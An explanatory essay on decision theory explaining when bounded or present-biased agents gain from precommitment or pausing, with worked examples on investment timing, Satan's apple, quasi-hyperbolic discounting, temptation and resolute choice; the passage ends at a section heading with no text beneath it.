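# Why bounded agents precommit and pause: uncertainty, computation and time pressure in decision theory

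## What commitments and pauses are, and how a fully informed agent acts

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a program. An agent *precommits* when it takes a step now that removes a later option, makes that option less attractive, or settles in advance what it will do. It *pauses* when it could act but deliberately waits. People precommit when they cut up their credit cards, carry a fixed amount of cash to a party, or rent a motel room for the day to write. They pause when they sleep on a job offer or wait for a test result before agreeing to surgery. Economists, decision theorists and philosophers of action have studied both habits. A natural first guess is that ignorance explains them, since someone who knew everything would presumably just do the best thing at the best time.

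The guess is right about only some commitments and pauses. One way to tell which is to start with an agent that has no limitations, work out what it would do, and then take away its advantages one at a time.

### Devices, plans and pauses

A *commitment device* is a precommitment that works by changing the later options or their payoffs, as a lock, a contract or a fine does. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economic literature, defines it as an arrangement that restricts an agent's future choices by making some of them more expensive, "perhaps infinitely expensive". Under this definition, the arrangement must serve mainly to help the agent carry out its own plans when the agent itself is the likely cause of failure, and it must not be meant to influence others strategically. Game theorists also apply the term to arrangements that use the same mechanism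 to influence others, such as the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which exists to deter an enemy.

Commitment devices range from hard to soft. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed instalment is fairly hard, and a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is very soft. Sometimes we need to know a person's motive to tell whether an arrangement is a commitment device. Bryan and colleagues point out that one shopper may buy in bulk to save a trip or to lock in a good habit, and another may buy a single candy bar to avoid eating a boxful.

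A *plan* doesn't change an agent's options or payoffs. Someone who decides on Monday to write an essay on Tuesday can still go to the beach on Tuesday without penalty, but she regards the question as closed and does not normally reopen it. LessWrong's wiki entry *Pre-Commitment* addresses whether deciding in advance is enough or whether an agent must set up a penalty large enough to deter itself from deviating. Its answer is that a precommitment binds an agent as long as the agent in fact follows through. That is true, but it doesn't explain when an agent with a reason to deviate will follow through, and plans and commitment devices can differ greatly in this respect.

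Pauses differ by what happens during them. In a pause to learn, the agent waits for a fact from outside, such as a laboratory result or next month's price, and so reduces its *empirical uncertainty*. In a pause to think, the agent reduces its *logical uncertainty* by working out what follows from what it already knows, without receiving new facts. For example, a buyer with a long bill has every figure but may still not know the total. People also pause to let anger or a craving subside, which affects their preferences more than their knowledge. Sometimes an agent delays simply because a later date is better, as when someone waits for fruit to ripen.

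### A small decision tree

A decision tree lays out a problem step by step. The agent picks the branch at a choice node, and an event outside its control determines the branch at a chance node. Each path ends in an outcome, which has a *utility*, a number for how much the agent values it. When outcomes depend on chance, the standard theory ranks acts by *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

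A fruit grower has a harvest in September. She can sell it at once for 60 or store it until December. The December price is equally likely to be high or low, and once she sees it she either sells the fruit fresh or presses it for cider. Storage is free, and she cares only about the money.

| December price | Probability | Sell fresh | Press for cider |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1/2 | 100 | 50 |
| Low | 1/2 | 20 | 50 |

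*Backward induction* solves such a tree from the end. In December, she would sell fresh for 100 if the price is high and press for 50 if it is low. Replacing the December choices with these values gives storing an expected utility of ½ · 100 + ½ · 50 = 75, which is more than the 60 she can have today. Her full policy is therefore to store now and follow those choices in December.

The policy is what decision theorists call *dynamically consistent*, meaning that the plan she judges best at the start is still the one she judges best at every later point it leads to. If the price is low in December, she wants to press, as she intended in September.

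Suppose a buyer offers her a binding contract in September to deliver the fruit fresh at the December price, whatever that turns out to be. That contract is worth ½ · 100 + ½ · 20 = 60. A binding contract with the cider mill is worth 50. A contract that copies her own policy is worth 75, but her policy is already worth that without a contract. No contract of this sort can be worth more to her than 75.

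In this tree, uncertainty gives her a reason to pause but no reason to commit. If she stored the fruit but had to choose between fresh and cider before seeing the price, she could expect at most 60, the same as selling today. The whole gain of 15 comes from seeing the price before choosing.

### Why the ideal agent gains nothing

Now give the agent every relevant fact. The chance nodes disappear, and only choices remain, each path leading to one outcome $z$ with utility $u(z)$. Let $Z$ be the set of all outcomes the agent can reach, and suppose there are finitely many paths, each with finitely many steps. Backward induction assigns a value to every point in the tree:

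$$V(z)=u(z)\ \text{at an outcome}, \qquad V(n)=\max_{m} V(m)\ \text{at a choice node } n,$$

where $m$ ranges over the nodes one step after $n$. Splitting a finite set into parts, taking the largest number in each part, and then taking the largest of those gives the largest number in the whole set. So the value at the root equals $\max_{z\in Z}u(z)$, the best outcome available anywhere in the tree.

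At every node along the best path, the best outcome is still within reach, a fully informed agent has the same knowledge and preferences as before, and no side branch leads to a better outcome. The agent therefore stays on the path or switches to an equally good one without losing anything.

A commitment device can do two things to this tree. It can remove outcomes, which leaves a smaller set $Z'$, or it can lower the utility of some of them, so that $u'(z)\le u(z)$. In either case

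$$\max_{z\in Z'}u'(z)\ \le\ \max_{z\in Z}u(z).$$

A plan changes neither the outcomes nor their utilities, so a fully informed agent acts as it would have without one. Pausing to learn or think gives it no new facts or conclusions, so it chooses the same act afterwards and may lose utility through the delay. The gain from planning or pausing is therefore at most zero.

The argument is short because it assumes so much:

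1. The agent is alone. Nobody predicts its choice or changes course because of its commitment.
2. It knows every fact that bears on the choice. For the result about commitments, known probabilities would do, as the grower's contracts illustrate; the result about pauses to learn needs the facts themselves.
3. Computation is free and takes no time.
4. Its preferences stay the same, and they concern outcomes only. Bryan and colleagues note that a taste for commitment can arise if preferences shift over time, depend on which other options are on the menu, or depend on the agent's own past decisions.
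5. It does what it chooses to do, without slips, and can count on this in advance.
6. There are finitely many options and finitely many steps.
7. Nobody pays it to sign. A firm may well compensate a customer for a long contract, but then the payment is the attraction. Bryan and colleagues exclude such contracts from their definition for that reason.

The inequality above is weak, so the ideal agent may be indifferent to a commitment. Bryan and colleagues make the same observation about Rachel, a runner who is about to start a ten-mile training session and signs a contract to pay a friend 1,000 dollars if she walks. They write that a "rational" Rachel might be indifferent to the contract, but with even slight uncertainty she would refuse it. Suppose she has a one in a hundred chance of twisting an ankle so badly that she would rather pay than run. The contract then costs her 10 dollars in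 expectation and brings no benefit, because she was going to run anyway.

Contrary to the first guess, an otherwise perfect agent finds commitment devices less attractive when it lacks information. If real runners sign such contracts, another assumption on the list must be false for them. The obvious candidate is the fourth, since a runner may expect to want something different at mile six.

### Waiting when there is nothing to find out

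In the benchmark, the agent gains nothing by pausing to learn or think, but she may still wait before acting. If the grower knew in September that the December price would be high, she would still store her fruit for three months and collect 100, even though she would learn nothing in that time.

Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, study the general form of this problem. A firm can pay a cost $C$, once and irrecoverably, for a project worth $V$, at a time of its choosing. If it waits for a higher $V$, its net benefit $V-C$ will be larger, but the firm must discount it more heavily because it comes later. They mainly consider values that fluctuate at random, but the same trade-off exists when nothing fluctuates.

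Suppose a project costs 100, is worth 100 today, and grows in value by 3% a year with certainty, while the firm discounts the future at 5% a year (both rates compounding continuously). Starting after $t$ years has a present value of

$$P(t)=e^{-0.05t}\left(100\,e^{0.03t}-100\right).$$

| Start, in years from now | Project worth | Worth less cost | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
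| 10 | 135 | 35 | 21.2 |
| 20 | 182 | 82 | 30.2 |
| 30.5 | 250 | 150 | 32.6 |
| 40 | 332 | 232 | 31.4 |
| 50 | 448 | 348 | 28.6 |

The best time to start is when waiting a little longer would add as much as it costs. Waiting adds 3% of $V$ a year and costs 5% a year on the net benefit that the firm postpones. Setting $0.03V=0.05(V-100)$ gives $V=250$. The project reaches that value after $\ln(2.5)/0.03$ years, or about 30.5. Starting then has a present value of about 32.6, compared with zero for starting today.

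The same number comes out of the general rule that Dixit and colleagues give for a randomly growing project. The firm should invest once $V$ reaches

$$V^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,C, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac12\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1)+\alpha\beta-\rho=0.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the growth rate, $\rho$ the discount rate, $\sigma$ the volatility of the project's value, and $\beta$ the positive root of the equation. With no volatility the equation reduces to $\beta=\rho/\alpha=5/3$, and $V^*$ is 250. In this case, a firm that waits until the project is worth two and a half times its cost is following a schedule it can calculate in advance, though it may look nervous about the future.

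Davis and Cairns (2012), in *Good timing*, state the rule for both certain and uncertain projects. Before the right moment, the return from delay exceeds the interest rate, and at the right moment it has fallen to that rate. When the example project is worth 150, waiting another year adds about 4.5 to a net benefit of 50, a return of 9%, so the firm should wait. When the project is worth 250, waiting another year adds 7.5 to a net benefit of 150, a return of 5%.

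Growth can make waiting worthwhile even without uncertainty. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, which first derived the threshold for such investments, state that the simple rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" holds only if future benefits have zero variance or their expected growth is minus infinity. Zero variance is not sufficient, though. The example has zero variance, and the simple rule is still off by thirty years because the project is growing. McDonald and Siegel also consider an opportunity that expires on a known date. On the last day, any project worth more than its cost is worth taking, and the firm works back from there to a threshold for each earlier day, again by backward induction. If the example opportunity lapsed after 20 years, the firm would start on the final day, for a present value of 30.2.

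Would the firm need to bind itself to so long a wait? Dixit and colleagues check whether a firm that reconsiders partway would arrive at a different threshold, and they prove that it would not. The discount factor from today to the start date is the product of two factors, one from today to the moment of reconsideration and one from there to the start. By that moment the earlier factor is a constant that multiplies every option equally, so it drops out of the comparison. After ten years the project is worth 135, and the firm still finds 250 best, now 20.5 years off. The schedule is dynamically consistent and no lock is necessary. (An agent that put extra weight on the immediate moment would have no such guarantee.)

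Predictable growth can produce longer waits than this. Lange and Teulings (2021), in *Irreversible investment under predictable growth*, consider an investor with a vacant plot in 1980s Manhattan who can build six storeys or twenty. Current rents justify the small building, but the large one would lose money at first. Rents are rising, however, and she cannot easily turn a low-rise into a high-rise later, so she may do better to build nothing yet. In their model, if growth is fast enough, it is optimal to keep the land empty however high the current rent, even when the growth is entirely predictable. They explicitly distinguish this effect from waiting under uncertainty, though uncertainty strengthens it. The effect depends on the investor being free to choose the building's size. If the size is fixed, she gains little by postponing, and the ordinary rule applies again. It is unclear whether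 the model explains much of the vacant land in booming cities, since other economists have blamed regulation. But it shows that a rational owner with a perfect forecast could leave a valuable site empty for years.

All of these waits fit the benchmark. Each starting date is one more branch of the tree, and the agent picks the branch with the highest value. Dixit and colleagues state that this requires growth to be slower than the discount rate. If the example project grew at 5% instead of 3%, a start after $t$ years would be worth $100-100e^{-0.05t}$. This value keeps rising towards 100 without reaching it, so a later start would always be worth more. A firm that always held out for a better date would never start and would receive nothing.

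### Complete facts, incomplete computation

Full information does not include the third assumption, free computation, though the term may suggest that it does. In chess, both players know the rules and see the whole board, and nothing is hidden or left to chance. Backward induction applies in principle, except that the two sides take turns choosing what is best for themselves. The rules and the position therefore determine which moves are best, but a player who knows both can still have no idea what to do, because finding those moves takes computation.

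The obstacle is the size of the tree. If each side had thirty legal moves at every turn, there would be $30^{20}$ lines of play, about $3.5\times10^{29}$, after ten moves each. Most games last longer than that.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish perfect from calculative rationality. A *perfectly rational* agent acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually arrives at the act that was right when it started thinking. They note that a calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. For a player with three minutes to spare, that is more than $10^{44}$ years. They conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, since choosing an act takes computation and computation takes time.

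They also note that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because an agent takes expectations over its own beliefs. Knowing the facts is therefore independent of having worked out their consequences. A pause could help the fruit grower, who reasons flawlessly but does not know the December price, if it lasts until December. It could also help the chess player, who knows everything there is to observe but cannot finish reasoning. She only needs to think, for as long as the thinking is worth more than the time it uses on her clock.

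For the same reason, the claim that an agent with full information has no use for a pause is ambiguous. If the information includes the result of every relevant computation, the claim follows from the benchmark. If it includes only observable facts, chess is a counterexample.

### Satan's apple

The sixth assumption is that options and steps are finite in number. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) shows what happens without it. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden, though she still gets to eat them. She wants most to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

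Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time, starting with piece 1. If she takes finitely many of the others, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she must leave the Garden whether or not she takes piece 1, so she may as well have it. Either way, she does better to take it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and loses the Garden.

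The original story has no numbers, but suppose piece $n$ is $1/2^n$ of the apple and expulsion lowers Eve's utility by the value of ten apples. Taking the first $k$ pieces then gives her $1-1/2^k$, while taking every piece gives her $1-10=-9$.

Suppose first that Eve must choose all her pieces at once. The benchmark assumed that a best outcome exists, but here none does, because taking one more piece improves on any finite number. Satan's inference also fails, because it depends on the same assumption. If one pair of trousers goes better than any other with every combination of shirt and shoes, and the wardrobe is finite, then the best outfit must include those trousers, since swapping them into any other outfit would improve it. This proof works only if there is a best outfit. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require an agent to take each dominant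 option. Eve should settle on some very large finite number of pieces and not worry that a larger one was available.

The case is harder if Eve decides about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within the hour. If she is sure that her choice about one piece has no influence on her later choices, she may treat the rest as given at each piece, and taking it is better. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is therefore rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled. To make this conclusion easier to accept, they replace her with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and each wanting only what is best for her. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the same reasoning applies to every other adviser.

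If there are only three pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and Eve is expelled only for taking all three, she can solve the problem by backward induction. Once she has the first two pieces, she will refuse the third, because taking it would get her expelled from the Garden. Knowing this, she takes pieces 1 and 2 and ends with 3/4, the best result available. This reasoning works because there is a last piece, at which expulsion depends on a single choice. In the infinite version, no single piece gets her expelled, and there is no last piece from which to start the induction.

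A commitment device would save her. If she can irrevocably bind herself at the start to take only the first million pieces, she stays in the Garden with practically the whole apple. The ability to bind herself is worth almost ten apples to her, even though she was fully informed, her preferences never changed, and she made no mistake in reasoning.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that plans Eve can revise do not help her at all. She can resolve to stop after a million pieces, but when she reaches piece 1,000,001 she is free to take it and better off if she does, and by hypothesis taking it will not change what she does next. They contrast her with Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Like Eve, Fred is certain that no single choice affects his later ones. But merely intending to keep saying "1" can help him if it makes him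 more likely to say it, and they call him irrational if he could form that intention and does not. The difference seems to be that Fred is indifferent on each occasion, so he has no reason to abandon his intention, while Eve has a reason to break hers every time.

Even a device has to be extraordinarily strong in her case. If it leaves an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she takes each later piece, then over infinitely many pieces she will, with probability 1, take infinitely many.

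A later paper, *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, describes the general pattern as a discontinuity at infinity, in which a series of choices gets better and better but the choice at its limit is far worse than the trend would suggest. The firm whose project grows at the discount rate is in a similar position, since its values climb towards 100 but the limit, never starting, is worth 0. Unlike Eve, the firm can end the matter on any day by starting. According to the paper, agents in Eve's position are also open to a money pump (a series of trades, each acceptable to them, that leaves them poorer for certain), even though their preferences show no obvious fault.

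Philosophers disagree about whether Eve's ruin counts against standard decision theory. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that it does not, because she suffers for her inability to bind herself and not for any irrationality. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If he is right, a disaster that strikes only agents who cannot bind themselves may still count against the rule they were following, and Eve may need a different rule more than she needs the device. If she keeps to the standard rule, the device is worth just as much on either view.

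## Commitment under certainty: when one's own preferences will change

Rachel's 1,000-dollar contract can make sense if she expects her preferences to change during the run, even if she knows every relevant fact. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) models agents like her under certainty. Strotz's consumer knows what she will own and want at every later date, and she may still pay to restrict her own choices.

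### How the weights shift

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock of goods to spread over a period of length $T$. At date $\tau$ she ranks the possible paths of consumption by

$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt,$$

where $C(t)$ is what she consumes at date $t$, $u$ is the satisfaction it brings her then, and $\lambda$ is the weight she gives to a date according to its distance from the present. Someone may care a great deal about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday. That reason belongs in $u$ and stays the same as the day approaches, whereas $\lambda$ changes because the distance shrinks.

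When a consumer reconsiders her plan after a delay $\Delta$, each remaining date is closer and so has a new weight. She will keep the old plan if all the weights have changed in the same proportion, because multiplying them by a common factor doesn't change which plan she prefers. For this to hold at every date and for every delay, the weights must have the form $\lambda(s)=k^s$, which means discounting at a constant rate. The firm that waited thirty years to start its project discounted at a constant 5%, so it didn't need to bind itself to its plan. Strotz shows that a consumer with any other weights will generally abandon her plan, even if everything turns out as she foresaw.

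Most current models of *present bias*, the extra weight people put on the immediate moment, use a simple departure from the constant rate called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Laibson (2018) writes it as

$$U_t=u_t+\beta\left(\delta u_{t+1}+\delta^2u_{t+2}+\delta^3u_{t+3}+\cdots\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant discount factor, and $\beta$, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate. Laibson illustrates the formula with $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=1$, so all later days count equally, each half as much as today.

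Suppose an agent with these weights can do a task tomorrow that costs her 6 in effort and pays 10 the day after.

| When she evaluates the task | Cost | Payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Tomorrow | −6 | +5 | −1 |

Today she wants the task done, but she can already work out that she will refuse to do it tomorrow. A device that makes her do it is therefore worth up to 2 to her today.

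A fine for skipping the task would be enough. It must exceed 1 if someone collects it immediately, or 2 if they collect it a day later, because she will then discount the fine by half too. Since nothing unexpected can happen, she does the task and never pays the fine.

In general, a task that costs $c$ and pays $v$ a day later attracts her from a distance if $v>c$, but on the day itself only if $\beta v>c$. The two judgements conflict when

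$$c<v<\frac{c}{\beta},$$

and a device is then worth $\beta(v-c)$ on the day before. For a task costing 6, the conflict covers payoffs between 6 and 12. Below that range she never wants the task, and above it she will do it unaided, so in neither case would she pay for a device.

Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect. An agent who halves the value of everything for each day of delay ($\beta=1$, $\delta=\tfrac12$) values the task at −0.5 today and −1 tomorrow. She is too impatient to do it, but her preference never changes, so she has no use for a commitment device.

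Strotz reports that he had his own university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, studies a consumer who can hold an asset that takes one period to sell. She cannot get the money in time to act on a sudden wish to spend, so the asset partly protects her savings. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may have lowered American savings rates by making such assets easier to turn into cash.

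Commitment devices are useful, but Strotz thinks uncertainty keeps people from using more of them. People do not know their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also pay to keep their options open. On this view, uncertainty is a reason not to use a commitment device, as it was in the case of Rachel's ankle.

### Knowing one's own bias

Strotz uses the term "spendthrift" for someone who keeps departing from her plans without expecting to. An agent who expects to depart from her plans can precommit, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, which he calls consistent planning. Economists now call an agent *naive* if she doesn't foresee her bias and *sophisticated* if she does.

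Suppose the task above is available every day, always with an immediate loss of 6 and a gain of 10 the next day. The naive agent decides each morning to do it tomorrow, and never does. The sophisticated agent never does it either, because she values it at −1 on any day she could start. Her foresight doesn't help her here without a commitment device, but only she sees a reason to get one.

In other tasks, foresight changes what the agent does. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) represents a task as a graph, a network of states joined by steps, with a cost on each step. The agent has to get from the start to the goal, and at every state she multiplies the cost of her next step by $b$. When $\delta=1$, $b$ equals $1/\beta$, so a present-bias factor of 0.5 means $b=2$.

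In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, the burden of writing a report is 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday, but it feels twice as large on the day of writing. On Thursday, the naive agent compares 2 for writing at once with 1.5 for writing on Friday, as she expects to do, and waits. On Friday, she compares 3 with 2.25 for Saturday, so she waits again and writes the report on Saturday. The sophisticated agent foresees on Thursday that she would let Friday pass. She therefore compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report on Thursday.

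If the report is due on Friday, though, both agents wait, because 1.5 is less than 2. On Thursday the sophisticated agent would welcome the earlier deadline because it replaces a cost that feels like 2 with one that feels like 1.5, although it raises her true cost from 1 to 1.5. An agent can therefore be willing to pay for a commitment device that makes her worse off over the whole task.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that there is a limit to such losses. On any task graph, a sophisticated agent pays at most $b$ times the lowest possible cost. Let $C_s(x)$ be what she will really pay from state $x$ onwards, and $C_o(x)$ the cost of the cheapest route from there. Suppose that at $x$ she steps to $y$, while the cheapest route goes to $z$. Since she chose $y$,

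$$b\,c(x,y)+C_s(y)\ \le\ b\,c(x,z)+C_s(z).$$

Her true cost, $c(x,y)+C_s(y)$, is no more than the left-hand side. If the limit holds at $z$, the right-hand side is at most $b\,c(x,z)+b\,C_o(z)$, which equals $b\,C_o(x)$. So the limit also holds at $x$, and repeating this step backward from the goal proves it at the start. The report due on Friday comes close to the limit if Friday's cost is just under 2.

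An agent may also know that she has a bias but misjudge its size. Kleinberg and colleagues call an agent *pessimistic* if she thinks her bias is $b'$, larger than its true value $b$, and prove that her cost is at most $b'$ times the lowest possible. But the cost of an *optimistic* agent, who underestimates her bias, can grow exponentially with the number of states, as a fully naive agent's can.

A small error about one's own bias is enough to cause a long and costly delay. Suppose a job costs 1 today, the cost grows by a factor of 1.95 each day, and the agent can postpone it at most ten times. Her true bias is 2, but she thinks it is 1.9. Each day, doing the job feels slightly worse than leaving it to tomorrow. She is sure she will do it tomorrow, because someone with a bias of 1.9 would. She postpones ten times and pays about 795. A sophisticated agent, who knows her bias is 2, does the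 job today for 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that most people underestimate their own bias, which is the dangerous way to misjudge it. But the results concern the worst graph for each type of agent and leave average performance open. On some graphs, a sophisticated agent takes a path with almost $b$ times the total weight of a naive agent's path.

Foresight can also make an agent harder to motivate. In another of their graphs, with $b=2$, a sophisticated agent sets out for a reward of 9, refuses to set out for 10, and sets out for 11. With a reward of 10, she foresees that she would finish by a costly route that she would have abandoned if the reward were 9. At the start, the whole trip therefore has a perceived cost of 11, so she refuses.

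When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, the naive agent does better than the sophisticated one. Suppose she can take a prize only once, and its value starts at 1 today and grows by a factor of 1.9 each day for ten days. With $b=2$, she will take it on the ninth day rather than wait for the tenth, because she gives an immediate prize twice the weight and waiting multiplies its value by only 1.9. The sophisticated agent foresees this, so she would take the prize on the eighth day. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so she takes 1 today. The naive agent expects to wait until the tenth day but takes about 323 on the ninth. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* had already described this reversal: a small present bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate.

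A small restriction lets the sophisticated agent do much better. If she cannot take the prize on the ninth day, then on the eighth she compares twice 170 with 613, and waits. This gives her a reason to wait on every earlier day too, so she collects 613 instead of 1. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any reward graph with $n>b$ states and any $k>2$, deleting a suitable set of steps, at most a fraction $2/k$ of the total, guarantees the agent at least $n^{-k}$ times the best original reward. Without deletions, her share of that reward can shrink exponentially as the graph grows.

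### Temptation without a change of mind

Strotz's agent pays for a device only if she would otherwise give in. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model someone who might pay even though she would resist. She chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. She values a menu $A$ at

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A}v(y),$$

where $u$ ranks meals as she would if she could commit to one, and $v$ measures how tempting each meal is. At lunch she orders whatever maximises $u+v$. The difference in $v$ between the most tempting meal and the one she orders is her cost of self-control.

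Suppose a vegetarian dish has $u=10$ and $v=0$, and a hamburger has $u=4$ and $v=3$. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10 to her, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. If the menu has both, she orders the vegetarian dish because its $u+v$ is 10 and the hamburger's is 7, but resisting the hamburger reduces the menu's value by 3, to 7. A vegetarian restaurant is therefore worth 3 more to her than one that serves both, even though she would order the same food at either. If the hamburger's temptation $v$ rises to 8, she orders it, the mixed menu is worth only 4, and the vegetarian restaurant is worth 6 more than the one that serves both.

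Her preferences never change between morning and lunch. The benchmark result fails for her because she cares about which options are on the menu as well as which meal she eats.

The formula depends on an axiom called Set Betweenness: if she likes menu $A$ at least as much as menu $B$, then the combined menu ranks between them. Gul and Pesendorfer admit that temptation might not work like this. Several tempting dishes together might wear her down more than any one of them, making the combined menu worse than either alone. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Temptation Driven Preferences*, argue for similar reasons that the axiom excludes plausible forms of temptation. Their objection concerns the exact formula, whereas the hamburger example needs only the weaker idea that refusing can take effort.

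### Devices or resolve

Homer's Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view of precommitment as a cold decision meant to forestall hot ones. In *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007), Ulysses is an office worker walking home past a bar called the Sirens. He wants to go home to Penelope and dinner, but he knows that when his friends call from the bar, he will prefer to join them.

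According to Verbeek, Elster advises using a device, such as a route that avoids the bar. Elster doubts that a decision alone could be enough. He takes preferring $x$ to $y$ to mean choosing $x$ when offered both, so nobody can choose against their own preference, and Ulysses will enter the bar if he can.

Edward McClennen, Richard Holton and Chrisoula Andreou have defended an alternative, usually called resolute choice. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when one believes it conflicts with one's present preferences. If rational agents can do this, she suggests, taking steps to penalise or remove options may be "needlessly roundabout", since Ulysses could decide to go home and then do so.

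The obvious objection is that Ulysses would be acting against his preference at the time. Elster's definition of preference rules this out. If Ulysses walks past the bar because he decided to, Elster would have to say that he preferred home after all. But whether a decision can get Ulysses past the bar is a question about what people do, and no definition of preference can answer it. Andreou and Verbeek treat preferences as comparative judgements of value. People can act against a preference in this sense, for instance out of habit or by following through on a plan without deliberating again.

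Strotz argues that it is "not rational" to follow an earlier plan just because it was once the best if another plan is better now. Verbeek replies that Ulysses has reason to distrust his judgement outside the bar, where he must decide quickly and may make a last-minute mistake. A plan protects him only if he sticks to it unless he gets new information. He predicted that his preferences would change, so the change is not new information.

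This reply works for Verbeek's Ulysses but not for the agent with the task, who knows all the facts, has done the arithmetic, and will make no mistake tomorrow. Her −1 correctly represents what she will prefer then. Verbeek accepts that Ulysses may not need to decide in advance when the danger of last-minute mistakes is minimal. His defence therefore depends on uncertainty about one's later judgement, which Strotz's model excludes.

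Some critics also object that a decision cannot create a reason that wasn't there before. Verbeek answers with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to flip a coin and give the treat to Jane on tails and to Peter on heads. Once the coin lands tails, fairness requires her to give Jane the treat, but only because of her decision. The example is convincing, but the mother has no reason to favour either child until she decides. Ulysses has a contrary preference, as Eve did at each piece of apple, so his decision has more to overcome.

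Andreou describes a different kind of argument, one that doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. She compares a person at different times to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Her example is saving for retirement. The task fits the same pattern if it comes up on both Monday and Tuesday, each time with an immediate loss of 6 and a gain of 10 the next day.

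| Days on which she works | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +1 | +9 |
| Monday only | −1 | +10 |
| Tuesday only | +2 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

On each of the two days, the agent would rather not work, whatever she does on the other day. But on each day she also prefers working both days to working neither. If she is resolute, she works both days, and so does better by the standards of each day than an agent who follows her preference each time and never works. She also doesn't need a commitment device.

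The argument doesn't explain why she should work on Tuesday. By then she has earned Monday's payoff and will keep it whether or not she works again, so no future benefit favours working. Defenders of resoluteness have to claim that it is rational to follow a beneficial policy to its end, and people who assess each act by its own consequences will disagree. The argument doesn't apply to a single task, because the self who does the work only loses by doing it.

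Resolve has another limit if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about temptation. An agent who is certain to refuse the hamburger still loses 3 units of utility by sitting in front of it, and she can avoid that loss only by choosing a different restaurant. Commitment devices have limits too. They may be hard to find or set up, and Andreou notes that a procrastinator may put off arranging one, so someone without a device may still sincerely want to change.

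### Whose ranking counts

A commitment device for the single task is worth 2 to today's self. It makes tomorrow's self worse off by 1 and gives the self of the day after 10 for no effort. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that in Strotz's model a change is clearly an improvement only if every self gains, so removing an option never clearly makes the agent better off. In their own model, removing a temptation clearly makes her better off, because they judge everything by her preferences in the morning, before the craving starts.

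Economists often judge such choices by the preferences of a "long-run self", who has the same $\delta$ but no present bias. The lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) attribute this standard to O'Donoghue and Rabin, who call a delay procrastination if a person without present bias would have acted. By this standard the task is worth −6 + 10 = 4, so she should do it. An argument for the standard is that every self accepts it for all dates except its own present, but the self who disagrees is also the one who has to do the work.

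Strotz doubted that any neutral standard exists. He called a person over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate, each tempted to favour himself while he can. He still thought Mr Smith could judge as well as anyone how to divide his money between 1960 and 1970, provided both dates were some way off. He therefore suggested letting people bind themselves if the commitment starts a couple of years later, but worried about commitments that bring immediate pleasure and a larger loss in the future.

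When time is measured in days, this rule distinguishes two of the devices above. When the agent signs up for the task, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so her present bias doesn't distort the comparison. When she welcomes the Friday deadline for her report, she avoids writing it that same day, and she likes the deadline only because of her bias.

However, being further from a choice does not always make the earlier self a better judge of it. Verbeek describes Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls revolting and has noticed that slightly older boys don't. A vow to avoid girls for life would mostly concern distant years, but Verbeek thinks Mark should not make it, because what is good for him will really have changed and he has no reason to distrust his older self. Mark's new preference will probably last, whereas the agent who refuses her task tomorrow will wish a day later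 that she had done it.

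## Commitment under certainty: when others predict or respond

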